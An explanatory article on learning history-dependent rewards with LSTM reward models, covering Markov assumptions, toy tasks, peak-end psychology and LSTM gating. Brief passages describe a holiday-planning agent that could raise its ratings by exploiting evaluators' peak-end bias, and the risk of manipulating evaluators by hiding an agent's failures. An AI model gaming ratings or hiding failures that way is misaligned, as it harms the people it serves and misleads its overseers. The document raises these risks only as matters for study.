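# LSTM reward models for history-dependent rewards: how they work, why they are used, and how they compare with attention and state augmentation

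## What does it mean for a reward to depend on history?

An LSTM reward model is a neural network that scores an artificial agent's behaviour and keeps a running memory, so the score for one moment can depend on what happened earlier. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal (the reward). In the textbook version, a programmer writes the reward as a formula. For many tasks, nobody knows what the formula should be. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, for example, but it is hard to write down what makes one graceful. Researchers therefore collect judgements of the agent's behaviour and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the reward an evaluator would assign. The evaluator may be a person or, in many experiments, a program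 used in place of one. LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a type of network that reads a sequence item by item and carries a vector of numbers from each item to the next.

Most reward models score each time step without using any information from earlier steps. This works as long as the current step contains everything the evaluator cares about, but often it doesn't.

### The usual assumption

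Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, a description of the current situation such as the position of a robot and the angles of its joints. The agent chooses an action aₜ according to its policy, a rule that maps states to actions, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁. If the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action, and the reward does too, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and a segment is a stretch cut out of it. The return G(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory:

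G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ)

A reward of the form R(s, a) is Markovian. If a trajectory's return is the plain sum of these rewards, two trajectories that contain the same state-action pairs in a different order have the same return. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1, but the plain sum is enough for most of what follows.

People find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour than to put a number on one. To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that turns two returns into the probability of a choice, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

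P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp G(τ₁) / (exp G(τ₁) + exp G(τ₂))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp G(τ₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))), the sigmoid of the difference between the two returns. The probability depends only on this difference: equal returns give 0.5, a lead of 1 for τ₁ gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts R to make the evaluator's actual choices probable.

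The Bradley–Terry formula compares two returns, however they were computed, so it does not require G to be a sum of R(s, a). The Markovian assumption enters one stage earlier, when the returns are computed, and researchers mostly make it without comment, even in recent papers that change much else. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study evaluators whose mistakes follow a pattern, and fit a reward on the current state and action. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add written reasons to the preferences, but also define the reward on state and action, and represent a trajectory by pooling representations of its single steps. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs replace the human evaluator with a vision-language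 model that ranks three to five images at a time. Each image is a single frame, so the labels cannot reflect history.

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke (2025) score whole trajectories with a set of tests and learn a return from the results, so the return could depend on the order of events. They then fit a reward r(s, a) whose sum over the trajectory comes as close as possible to the learned return. This last stage loses whatever depended on the order of the steps rather than on the steps themselves.

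This is understandable, because these papers mostly test on walking, running and simple manipulation with a robot arm, where joint angles, speeds and object positions probably contain most of what an evaluator wants to know. Problems arise with other kinds of tasks.

### Adding a hidden state

A more general form of the return comes from Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They let the reward depend on one more quantity, a hidden state h that builds up over the trajectory:

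G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The update rule δ takes the old hidden state and the current state and action, and returns the new hidden state. Every episode starts from the same hidden state, h₀. Within each step, δ updates the hidden state first, then R computes the reward from the updated value, and then the environment moves to the next state. This is why the index on h is t+1, and it means an event can affect the reward at the step on which it happens.

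The formula alone rules out very few rewards. If δ appended each new state and action to a list, h would be the complete history, and any reward that depends on the past and present would fit. The formula becomes useful when a small h, such as one bit or one number, is enough.

h can be a fact about the world that the evaluator notices but the state leaves out, such as whether a robot has already picked up its tool. It can also be something in the evaluator's mind, such as a mood or memory that affects their response to what comes next. Psychologists have a fair amount of evidence that people's ratings are affected in this way. Early and colleagues find the psychological reading more interesting, but the mathematics is the same for both, and fitting a model to labels doesn't reveal which one applies. For example, a gymnastics judge who takes marks off for a repeated element might be keeping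 track of the routine or getting bored.

This form requires that, given the current state and action, the next state has the same probabilities whatever the hidden state h is. Events in the environment can change h, but h can't directly affect what happens in the environment. This separates the problem from partial observability in general, where variables that the agent can't see can affect what happens next. Suppose h records whether a robot has collected a key. If the key only changes how much the evaluator values the robot's later behaviour, the condition holds. If the key also opens a door in the robot's path, the condition fails, because the same state and action lead to different places depending on whether the robot has the key. An agent with access to h can use it to choose actions without violating the condition, because the formula already accounts for the action.

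The condition also makes h easier to track. In a partially observable environment, the agent can usually do no better than keep probabilities over what it can't see. Here, the states and actions so far determine h exactly, so anyone who knows h₀ and δ can compute it. However, some examples fit the condition only partly. Suppose a household robot's ratings depend on its owner's mood. δ can account for a bad mood caused by the robot's clumsiness, but not one caused by a bad night's sleep, because its inputs include nothing about the night.

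### Two small tasks: Key and Charger

Early and colleagues built several test tasks in which the reward depends on history. Two of them, Key and Charger, are simple enough to work through by hand. In both, the agent moves around a square with sides of length 1. At each step it moves up, down, left or right by 0.1, or stays still, with a little random noise added. An episode lasts 100 steps. The state contains only the agent's position (x, y). A treasure zone lies near the top of the square.

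In the Key task, the treasure is worthless until the agent has collected a key from a second zone near the bottom. The hidden state, h, is one bit. It starts at 0, switches to 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and stays at 1 for the rest of the episode. Each step in the treasure zone earns a reward of h, which is 0 without the key and 1 with it. The reward is 0 everywhere else.

The Charger task replaces the bit with a quantity, the charge. A strip along the bottom of the square is a charging zone, where each step earns no reward but adds 0.02 to the charge, up to a maximum of 1. Each step in the treasure zone earns a reward equal to the current charge.

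How long should the agent charge? Suppose it spends six of its 100 steps travelling, which leaves 94 to divide between the two zones. If it charges for n steps (with n at most 50), it arrives with a charge of 0.02·n and has 94 − n steps left to spend in the treasure zone. The return is

0.02 · n · (94 − n)

| Steps charging | Charge on arrival | Steps in treasure | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 84 | 16.8 |
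| 24 | 0.48 | 70 | 33.6 |
| 47 | 0.94 | 47 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 44 | 44.0 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 24 | 24.0 |

The best plan splits the available steps evenly, 47 and 47, so it spends half of them in a place where the reward is always zero. An agent that leaves that place after 24 steps gives up about a quarter of the possible return. One that stays past 50 loses a full unit of return for every extra step, because the charge has already reached its maximum.

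Neither reward can be written as a function of position alone. In the Charger task, for example, the correct reward for an agent in the middle of the treasure zone, at (0.5, 0.8), is 0.48 if it charged for 24 steps, 0.94 if it charged for 47, and 0 if it never charged. A function of position returns a single number for (0.5, 0.8), so it is wrong in at least two of these cases. Adding the action as an input doesn't help, because the agent is standing still in all three.

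A function R(s, a) that gets single steps wrong can't be relied on to get the totals right either, for instance by giving the agent a bonus for visiting the key zone. Suppose the agent starts halfway up the square, there is no noise, and it makes two round trips. One goes down through the key zone and back, and the other goes up to the treasure zone, where the agent stays for 20 steps, and back. The return is 20 if the agent fetches the key first and 0 if it goes to the treasure first. But the two trajectories contain exactly the same state-action pairs in a different order, so any R(s, a) gives them the same total. The Bradley–Terry formula then assigns each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, although any sensible evaluator would readily choose the one that fetches the key first.

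The same failure appears in practice. When Early and colleagues trained a reward model without memory to predict returns in the Key task, its mean squared error was 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for their three LSTM models. The model without memory had the same kind of training data and plenty of layers, but no input that distinguished an agent with the key from one without it.

### Where the problem comes from

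The formal problem long predates reward models. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) studies it in planning, where a designer knows what the agent should do and wants to compute a good policy. In the paper's example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. If the state records only what is happening now, requested and unrequested deliveries look identical.

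A decision process with non-Markovian reward is a Markov decision process except that its reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far, s₀ to sₙ, instead of only the last one. The standard methods for finding a policy then no longer apply directly, because they compute a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, which makes sense only if a state is worth the same on every visit. A policy may also need to choose different actions in the same state depending on how the agent got there.

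Nobody can write out such a reward function case by case, because there are infinitely many histories. Bacchus and colleagues describe it with a finite list of formulas in a logic of the past, which has operators for "once", "always", "previously" and "since". Each formula has a numerical reward, which the agent receives at every step where the formula is true of the history so far. To give more reward for faster service, for example, one can attach r₁ to "coffee now, request one step ago", r₂ to "coffee now, request within the last two steps" and r₃ to "coffee now, request within the last three steps". A delivery after one step then earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃, while a delivery after three steps earns only r₃.

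The Key task takes a single formula in this language, which is true if the agent is in the treasure zone now and has been in the key zone at some point. The Charger task can also be expressed, but awkwardly. It takes fifty formulas worth 0.02 each, where the i-th is true if the agent is in the treasure zone now and has spent at least i steps charging. A single number that goes up by 0.02 with each step of charging, to a maximum of 1, does the same job.

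Bacchus and colleagues could use the formulas to enlarge the state automatically with just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. Their method requires someone to have written the formulas, but a reward model starts with only the evaluator's judgements, and neither R nor δ is known in advance.

### What no Markovian reward can express

The Key task shows that one particular reward can't be written as a function of position. But a designer may accept any reward that makes the agent behave well. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a Markovian reward can always be found for a task given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They showed that, for each of these forms, there are environments and tasks where no Markovian reward on the given states produces the required ordering.

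Their proof for trajectories needs only two steps. The agent chooses between actions a₁ and a₂ in state s₀, and then between the same two actions in state s₁. The designer wants it to use each action exactly once, so there are two good trajectories (a₁ then a₂, or a₂ then a₁) and two bad ones (the same action twice). With a discount factor γ, the returns of the two good trajectories add up to

R(s₀, a₁) + γR(s₁, a₂) + R(s₀, a₂) + γR(s₁, a₁)

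The returns of the two bad trajectories contain the same four terms as those of the two good ones, so both pairs have the same total return. If both good trajectories had higher returns than both bad ones, the good pair would have the larger total. So no choice of R works, whatever the value of γ. One bit of memory solves the problem. Let h record the first action, and give a reward of 1 at the second step if the second action is different.

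Abel and colleagues tested whether such failures occur only in contrived examples. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and counted how many of these sets a Markovian reward could express. In nearly every setting, it could not express all of them. This shows that the failures aren't confined to hand-picked cases, but it is weaker evidence of how often they occur in practice, because nobody wants an agent to learn a random set of policies.

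The result also has two limits. First, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) points out, Abel and colleagues give a counterexample for each type of task, but no necessary and sufficient condition for a task to be expressible. They do give an efficient algorithm that decides whether any one task in a finite environment is expressible. Second, the theorem holds for a fixed set of states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies that the restriction applies to rewards that are Markovian on the same states that already suffice to predict the environment's transitions. Those states need not suffice to determine the reward. In the Key task, the agent's position is enough to predict where it will go next, but not to determine the reward for its time in the treasure zone.

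Abel and colleagues doubted that rewards that depend on the full history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. This is a reasonable concern. With five actions and 100 steps, the Charger task allows about 8 × 10⁶⁹ action sequences, and any set of labels can cover only a tiny fraction of them. But computing the reward requires only a single number between 0 and 1 from each sequence. The evaluator's labels don't include that number, so the model has to learn both what to remember and how to update it.

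## Do people's judgements of behaviour depend on what came before?

The rewards in the Key and Charger tasks depend on history because researchers designed them that way. But most reward models are meant to capture human judgements, so adding memory is only worthwhile if those judgements depend on what came before. The best-known evidence that they do comes from experiments in which people judged whole episodes of pain after they ended.

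### Worst moments and endings

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When the students then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one, even though it involved more pain overall.

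The choice depended on whether the ending felt milder. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a 14-point scale during the last half minute, 17 chose the long trial. Six of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, chose the short trial. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little to do with their choice. In a replication without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

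Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule: people judge an episode mainly by its worst (or best) moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier experiment they describe, people read series of discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged how bad each episode was overall. A combination of the peak and final ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in these judgements, and duration added only 3%. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of peak and end (6 versus 8).

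Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, who rated their pain every 60 seconds and evaluated the whole procedure straight afterwards and again a month later. Pain at the worst and final moments predicted these evaluations well, but duration had no significant effect, even though the procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The doctor and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the ratings, and they too neglected duration. They are the closest match to someone labelling an agent's behaviour, because they judged the episode from the outside.

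### How robust is the effect?

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients to test whether a milder ending changes how patients remember the procedure. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but less painful than what comes before. These patients reported less pain at the end (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

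This is good evidence that endings matter, but it is weaker evidence against a simple sum than the cold-water experiment. The modified procedure took only about a minute longer on average, and the average pain during it was slightly lower. Average pain multiplied by duration is about 97 for the modified procedure and 99 for the ordinary one. A simple sum therefore correctly predicts that patients would remember the modified procedure slightly more favourably, but the trial found a larger difference, of 10%.

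The same patients' average pain also predicted their memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than their peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did. Duration barely predicted them (0.10). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a similar pattern. The peak-end rule correlated with people's overall evaluations at 0.58, about as strongly as the plain average did, and duration had essentially no effect.

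Duration neglect is a problem for reward models only when the segments being compared differ in length, and preference datasets usually pair segments of equal length. When the lengths are equal, the segment with the higher average also has the higher sum, so a simple sum should predict people's choices about as well as the peak-end rule does.

The effect also varies with the kind of experience and the way researchers ask about it. Mah and Bernstein (2019) tried to replicate a study of small, simple, pleasant experiences and found little evidence of the peak-end rule in children or adults. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, found that people neglect duration when they see an episode as a list of numbers, but not when they see it as a graph. In research on well-being, Scharbert and colleagues (2025) report that the size of peak and end effects depends on whether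 the question is global or more specific. An evaluator's bias may therefore come partly from the labelling screen, though none of these studies asked people to judge an artificial agent's behaviour.

### What a model without memory would learn

A model that adds up discomfort predicts that students will choose the short cold-water trial. A reward model without memory instead learns its own reward for each state, so it could fit the students' choices perfectly by giving the slowly warming water a positive reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 22-to-10 split corresponds to a difference in return of ln(22/10), or about 0.79, so the last 30 seconds would need a total reward of about +0.79.

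But that model would also predict that people prefer slowly warming water to taking their hand out. Kahneman and colleagues don't believe the students would have stayed in if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. An agent trained on such a reward would keep people's hands in the water. The mistake couldn't be detected from the original choices, but it could be detected by comparing the same moments in a different order. For example, the peak-end rule gives 2-5-8 a score of 8 and 8-5-2 a score of 5, while any sum of fixed rewards gives them the same total.

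With a hidden state, a reward model can follow the peak-end rule exactly. The hidden state needs two numbers, the worst discomfort so far and the most recent discomfort, both starting at 0. Their average is a running score for the episode, and the reward at each step is the amount by which this score falls:

| Step | Discomfort | Worst so far | Running score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
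| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The rewards add up to −6, which matches the peak-end score. The last step earns +2 even though it hurts, because it hurts less than the 8 before it. The same discomfort at the start of an episode would earn −4.

### Different causes of the same misfit

When a simple sum fails to predict an evaluator's choices, there are at least three possible explanations:

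- The reward for a step depends on history, as it does in the Key task.
- Each step has a fixed reward, but some steps count for more than others in the final judgement. The peak-end rule is usually understood this way.
- The evaluator is judging something other than reward, such as whether the agent made good decisions.

Labels on whole trajectories can't show whether a reward depends on history or the steps are weighted unequally. Any overall score can be split into step-by-step changes in a running score, as in the table, so unequal weights can always be rewritten as a reward with memory. The Preference Transformer, an attention model covered later, multiplies each step's reward by a learned importance weight, but an LSTM could fit the same judgements without explicit weights. Both descriptions give every trajectory the same return, so the same behaviour is best under both. The distinction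 matters mainly to someone who wants to remove the weights and keep the underlying rewards.

If the evaluator is judging decisions, the model may not need memory at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare segments by their regret, meaning how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done. Let V\*(s) be the highest return the agent can expect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

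regret = V\*(first state) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V\*(last state))

Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step, so V\* is −5. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it has earned −2 and V\* is now −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, it has also earned −2, but V\* is now −7, so its regret is 4. A model that uses only the sum of rewards gives the two segments equal chances of being preferred. The regret model applies the same sigmoid as before to the difference in regret, and gives the segment that approaches the goal a 98% chance.

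Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. They taught people the rewards as sums of money: reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and ordinary road cost $1 per move. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these modestly better than the sum of rewards did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. This means the regret model gave a probability of roughly 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for the simple sum. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret model did so more often with fewer.

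The rewards in this game were Markovian, and the participants had learned them before giving any preferences, so history-dependent rewards don't explain why the simple sum fitted worse. The regret of each step depends only on the current state and action, so a model without memory could fit these preferences by learning each step's negative regret instead of its reward. Using an LSTM would only make the model more likely to fit noise.

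The regret model makes the same predictions as the sum of rewards when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. If a simple sum still fails to predict people's judgements under these conditions, regret can't be the reason, and a history-dependent reward or unequal weighting becomes more likely.

### What evaluators believe about the agent

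The regret model compares the agent with a perfect one, but evaluators may have a less capable agent in mind. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace the perfect agent in the formula with the agent the evaluator imagines. Two evaluators who want the same outcome can therefore give opposite labels. For example, an evaluator who imagines a car that never slips might prefer a short route along a cliff edge, while one who imagines a car that sometimes slips might reject it.

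In an experiment on whether beliefs affect labels, some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious drives than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The control group didn't differ significantly from either, so it isn't clear which video made the difference. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

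In this study, what people had seen earlier changed their judgements. But they saw it before the clips began, so it wasn't part of any trajectory they labelled. A reward model whose only input is the trajectory can't recover that information, with or without an LSTM. The researchers also shuffled the order of the pairs to keep order effects out of the results, so the study doesn't measure whether one comparison influences the next.

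### When history should matter

The evidence from psychology is mostly about biases, but people often have good reasons to take history into account. Many tasks have parts that must happen in a certain order. For example, a kitchen robot can chop salad and then raw chicken on the same board, but chopping the chicken first makes the salad unsafe. An evaluator can reasonably prefer the robot that chops the salad first, even though the chopping looks the same in both cases if the state records only the positions of the robot and the food.

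People's needs also change with experience. Someone may rate a curry highly on Monday but poorly on Wednesday if the household robot has served it every night. Both ratings are accurate, because the value of another curry depends on what the person has eaten recently, even if their taste in food hasn't changed. A model without memory could only learn an average rating for curry, and would miss the value of variety.

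These cases are a stronger argument for memory than the peak-end rule, because a model needs the history even when the evaluator judges perfectly. The argument also doesn't depend on the disputed size of a psychological effect.

### Should an agent act on a biased judgement?

Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' ratings after each trip. If the ratings follow the peak-end rule, the agent can earn high ratings by spending most of the budget on one spectacular day and a pleasant last evening. Improving the other days would do little to raise the ratings. The agent could also make a customer queue for two days instead of two hours without lowering the rating, as long as the worst moment got no worse.

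One view is that the agent should correct for this. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long cold-water trial a mistake, because adding pain to an episode can only make it worse and the students gave no reason to think the extra pain was worthwhile. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." An agent that acts on such preferences gives people experiences they would reject at the time.

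On the other hand, people live with their memories, and those memories affect what they do next. In the trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, 45% of the patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. If a gentler ending brings more patients back for a procedure that can detect cancer, a few extra minutes of mild discomfort may be worth it. But the evidence for this benefit is weak. The return rate was 53% with the gentler ending and 48% without it, a difference that was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history and test results.

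Correcting a judgement also means someone else decides which part of it is wrong. The students had experienced both trials, and people usually trust a choice made from experience more than one made from a description. Kahneman and colleagues point out that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory of a procedure, yet most who had tried both versions would probably choose the longer one. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count.

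Early and colleagues also leave the question open, but argue that the reward model has to represent the bias in either case. A designer who wants to remove the bias must first identify it, and ratings of whole trajectories aren't enough for this because they don't separate the reward for each step from its weight in the final judgement. A correction that ignored history would also discard the evaluator's good reasons for caring about raw chicken or a third night of curry. Ratings during the episode, like those the colonoscopy patients gave every minute, would help to distinguish a bad moment from one that was given too much weight, but they take far more of the evaluator's time.

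Some biases may be easier to reduce before the evaluator gives a label. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing evaluators how the agent currently behaves, so that their beliefs about it are accurate. They recommend choosing representative examples, because the same method could be used to manipulate evaluators, for instance by hiding the agent's failures.

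## How does an LSTM carry a summary of a trajectory?

So far, every hidden state has had a hand-written update rule, but a reward model has to learn one from the evaluator's labels. A plain recurrent network is the simplest network that could do this, but it usually fails when the relevant event happened long ago. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced the LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory* to fix this problem.

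### Why plain recurrent networks lose distant events

A plain recurrent network carries a vector h from step to step and updates it with the rule

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ + b)

Here xₜ is a list of numbers that describes the current state and action. The weights W, U and b stay the same at every step of a trajectory and change only during training. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. This rule is one possible form of δ, the update rule in the formula for history-dependent returns, so in principle a plain recurrent network can store the key bit.

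The problem arises in training, when the program computes the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the Key task, the model may predict the wrong reward when the agent is in the treasure zone because it failed to store the key 60 steps earlier. To correct this, the program has to trace the error back through all 60 updates, each of which multiplies the error signal by a factor. With a single hidden number, this factor is U times the slope of tanh at that step.

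The product of many such factors is usually either tiny or enormous. If each factor is 0.9, only 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, so the early event has practically no influence on training (the vanishing gradient problem). If each factor is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold and the weights change erratically (the exploding gradient problem).

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked out when the signal shrinks in networks that use the sigmoid σ from the Bradley–Terry model instead of tanh. The slope of σ is at most 0.25, so the signal shrinks at every step if the weights are smaller than 4 in absolute value. Larger weights generally don't help, because they push the network onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it magnifies the effect of recent events as much as that of distant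 ones.

In one of their tests, a network read one of two sequences that differed only in the first and last symbols, and had to predict the last symbol from the first. An older kind of recurrent network succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the delay was 4 steps, but never succeeded when it was 10 steps, even after 5 million sequences.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed a simple remedy for exploding gradients called clipping, which scales the gradient down if its overall size exceeds a limit. Scaling the gradient up doesn't solve the opposite problem, vanishing gradients, because it also enlarges the contribution of recent steps. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes another remedy for explosion, which is to trace the error back only a fixed number of steps. This would work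 badly for the Key task, because with a limit of 50 steps, training could never use an error in the treasure zone to correct a failure to store the key 60 steps earlier.

### Cells and gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber solved this with a memory cell whose value is multiplied by exactly 1 as it passes from one step to the next. An error signal travelling back along this path keeps its size over any number of steps. In the test with two sequences, a network with one such cell succeeded in every trial with a delay of 100 steps, after training on about 5,000 sequences on average.

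If the same weight connects an input to the cell at every step, training will push that weight up to store useful values and down to protect them from later inputs. The weight on the cell's output has the same conflict, because the stored value is useful at some steps and disruptive at others. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber resolved both conflicts with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. An input gate multiplies what enters the cell, and an output gate multiplies what leaves it.

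The 1997 cell had no gate for erasing its contents. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, pointed out that the stored value may grow until the network breaks down if inputs arrive in a continuous stream with no marked points for resetting it. They added a forget gate, which lets the cell learn when to reset itself. A reward model usually resets at the start of each episode, but the forget gate is still useful within an episode.

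The version that most people now use has six parts:

| Part | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ + bᶠ) | Sets how much of the old cell value stays |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ + bⁱ) | Sets how much of the candidate enters the cell |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(Wᵍxₜ + Uᵍhₜ + bᵍ) | Gives a possible new value, between −1 and 1 |
| Cell | cₜ₊₁ = fₜcₜ + iₜgₜ | Stores the result |
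| Output gate | oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ + bᵒ) | Sets how much of the cell is readable from outside |
| Output | hₜ₊₁ = oₜ tanh(cₜ₊₁) | Goes to the reward layer and to the gates at the next step |

The superscripts are labels for the weights, not powers. With several cells, each quantity becomes a vector with one entry per cell. Papers usually call h the hidden state, although an LSTM carries both c and h forward.

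With a forget gate, each step along the path through the cell multiplies the error signal by fₜ instead of 1, so the gate's value determines both how long the cell keeps a fact and how far back the error signal can travel during training. If the input to an untrained forget gate is close to 0, the gate's value is about 0.5, and only about 10⁻³⁰ of the signal remains after 100 steps. Programmers therefore often set the gate's bias to a positive number before training.

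### One cell in the Key task

A single cell with hand-picked weights is enough to remember the key. Let k be 1 when the agent is in the key zone and 0 elsewhere. A few ordinary network layers in front of the LSTM can compute k from the agent's position. Then set

forget gate = σ(10 − 20k), input gate = σ(20k − 10), candidate = tanh(10k)

Suppose the agent spends only step 20 in the key zone. The cell starts at 0, and its value changes as follows:

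| Step | k | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.99991 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.99637 |

Before the agent reaches the key zone, the candidate is 0, so the cell stays at 0. In the zone, the forget gate closes and the input gate opens, which replaces the old value with 1. Afterwards the gates switch back and the cell keeps almost all of its value. If the agent returns to the key zone, the network writes a 1 over the existing 1, so a second visit doesn't count as a second key.

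After 100 steps, about 99.5% of the stored value remains. With a forget gate fixed at 0.9, it would be about 0.003%. Small differences in the gate matter a lot over long stretches:

| Input to the forget gate | Gate value | Left after 100 steps | Left after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.003% | Almost nothing |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.8% | Almost nothing |
| 5 | 0.993 | 51% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 99.5% | 98% |

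The model still has to turn the stored bit into a reward. If the output gate stays open, h is tanh(1), or about 0.76, once the agent has the key, and 0 before that. Let z be 1 in the treasure zone and 0 elsewhere. A final layer can then compute the reward as

max(0, z + h/0.76 − 1)

which is about 1 when the agent has the key and is in the treasure zone, and 0 otherwise.

Some tasks need a cell whose value decays over time. For the person who gets tired of curry, suppose each step is one day, the forget gate is 0.7, and each curry adds 1 to the cell. After three days of curry in a row, the cell holds 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19. After a week without curry, it has fallen to 0.18, and the person would enjoy curry again.

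### The Charger task as a running total

In the Charger task, the cell has to add to its value instead of replacing it. Here k is now 1 in the charging zone. The forget gate stays at σ(10) throughout, the input gate is still σ(20k − 10), and the candidate is tanh(0.02k), which is almost exactly 0.02 in the zone. Each charging step therefore adds about 0.02. After 47 steps the cell holds 0.939, compared with a true charge of 0.94, and by the end of the episode it has decayed only to about 0.937.

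An LSTM can learn solutions of this kind. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's adding problem, a network reads a long series of random numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of the marked numbers at the end. It receives one error signal per sequence, much as a reward model may receive one label per trajectory. With sequences of 100 to 110 steps, the LSTM needed about 74,000 training sequences on average, and then got all but one of 2,560 test sequences right. With sequences ten times as long, it needed about 853,000 training sequences.

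Hochreiter and Schmidhuber generated a new sequence for every update. Nobody is likely to collect 74,000 human ratings for one task, but a reward model can train on the same labels many times. For the Charger task, Early and colleagues used 5,000 trajectories and made up to 250 passes through the training data.

The running total doesn't yet stop at 1. The simplest fix is to let the cell count past 1 and apply the cap when the model computes the reward, using

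min(c, 1) = c − max(0, c − 1)

An ordinary layer can compute this easily, though it receives tanh(c) rather than c and so must also invert the tanh. This works because the charge never goes down. If collecting treasure used up charge, a cell that had counted to 1.4 would hold 1.1 after losing 0.3 and still look full, although the true charge would be 0.7.

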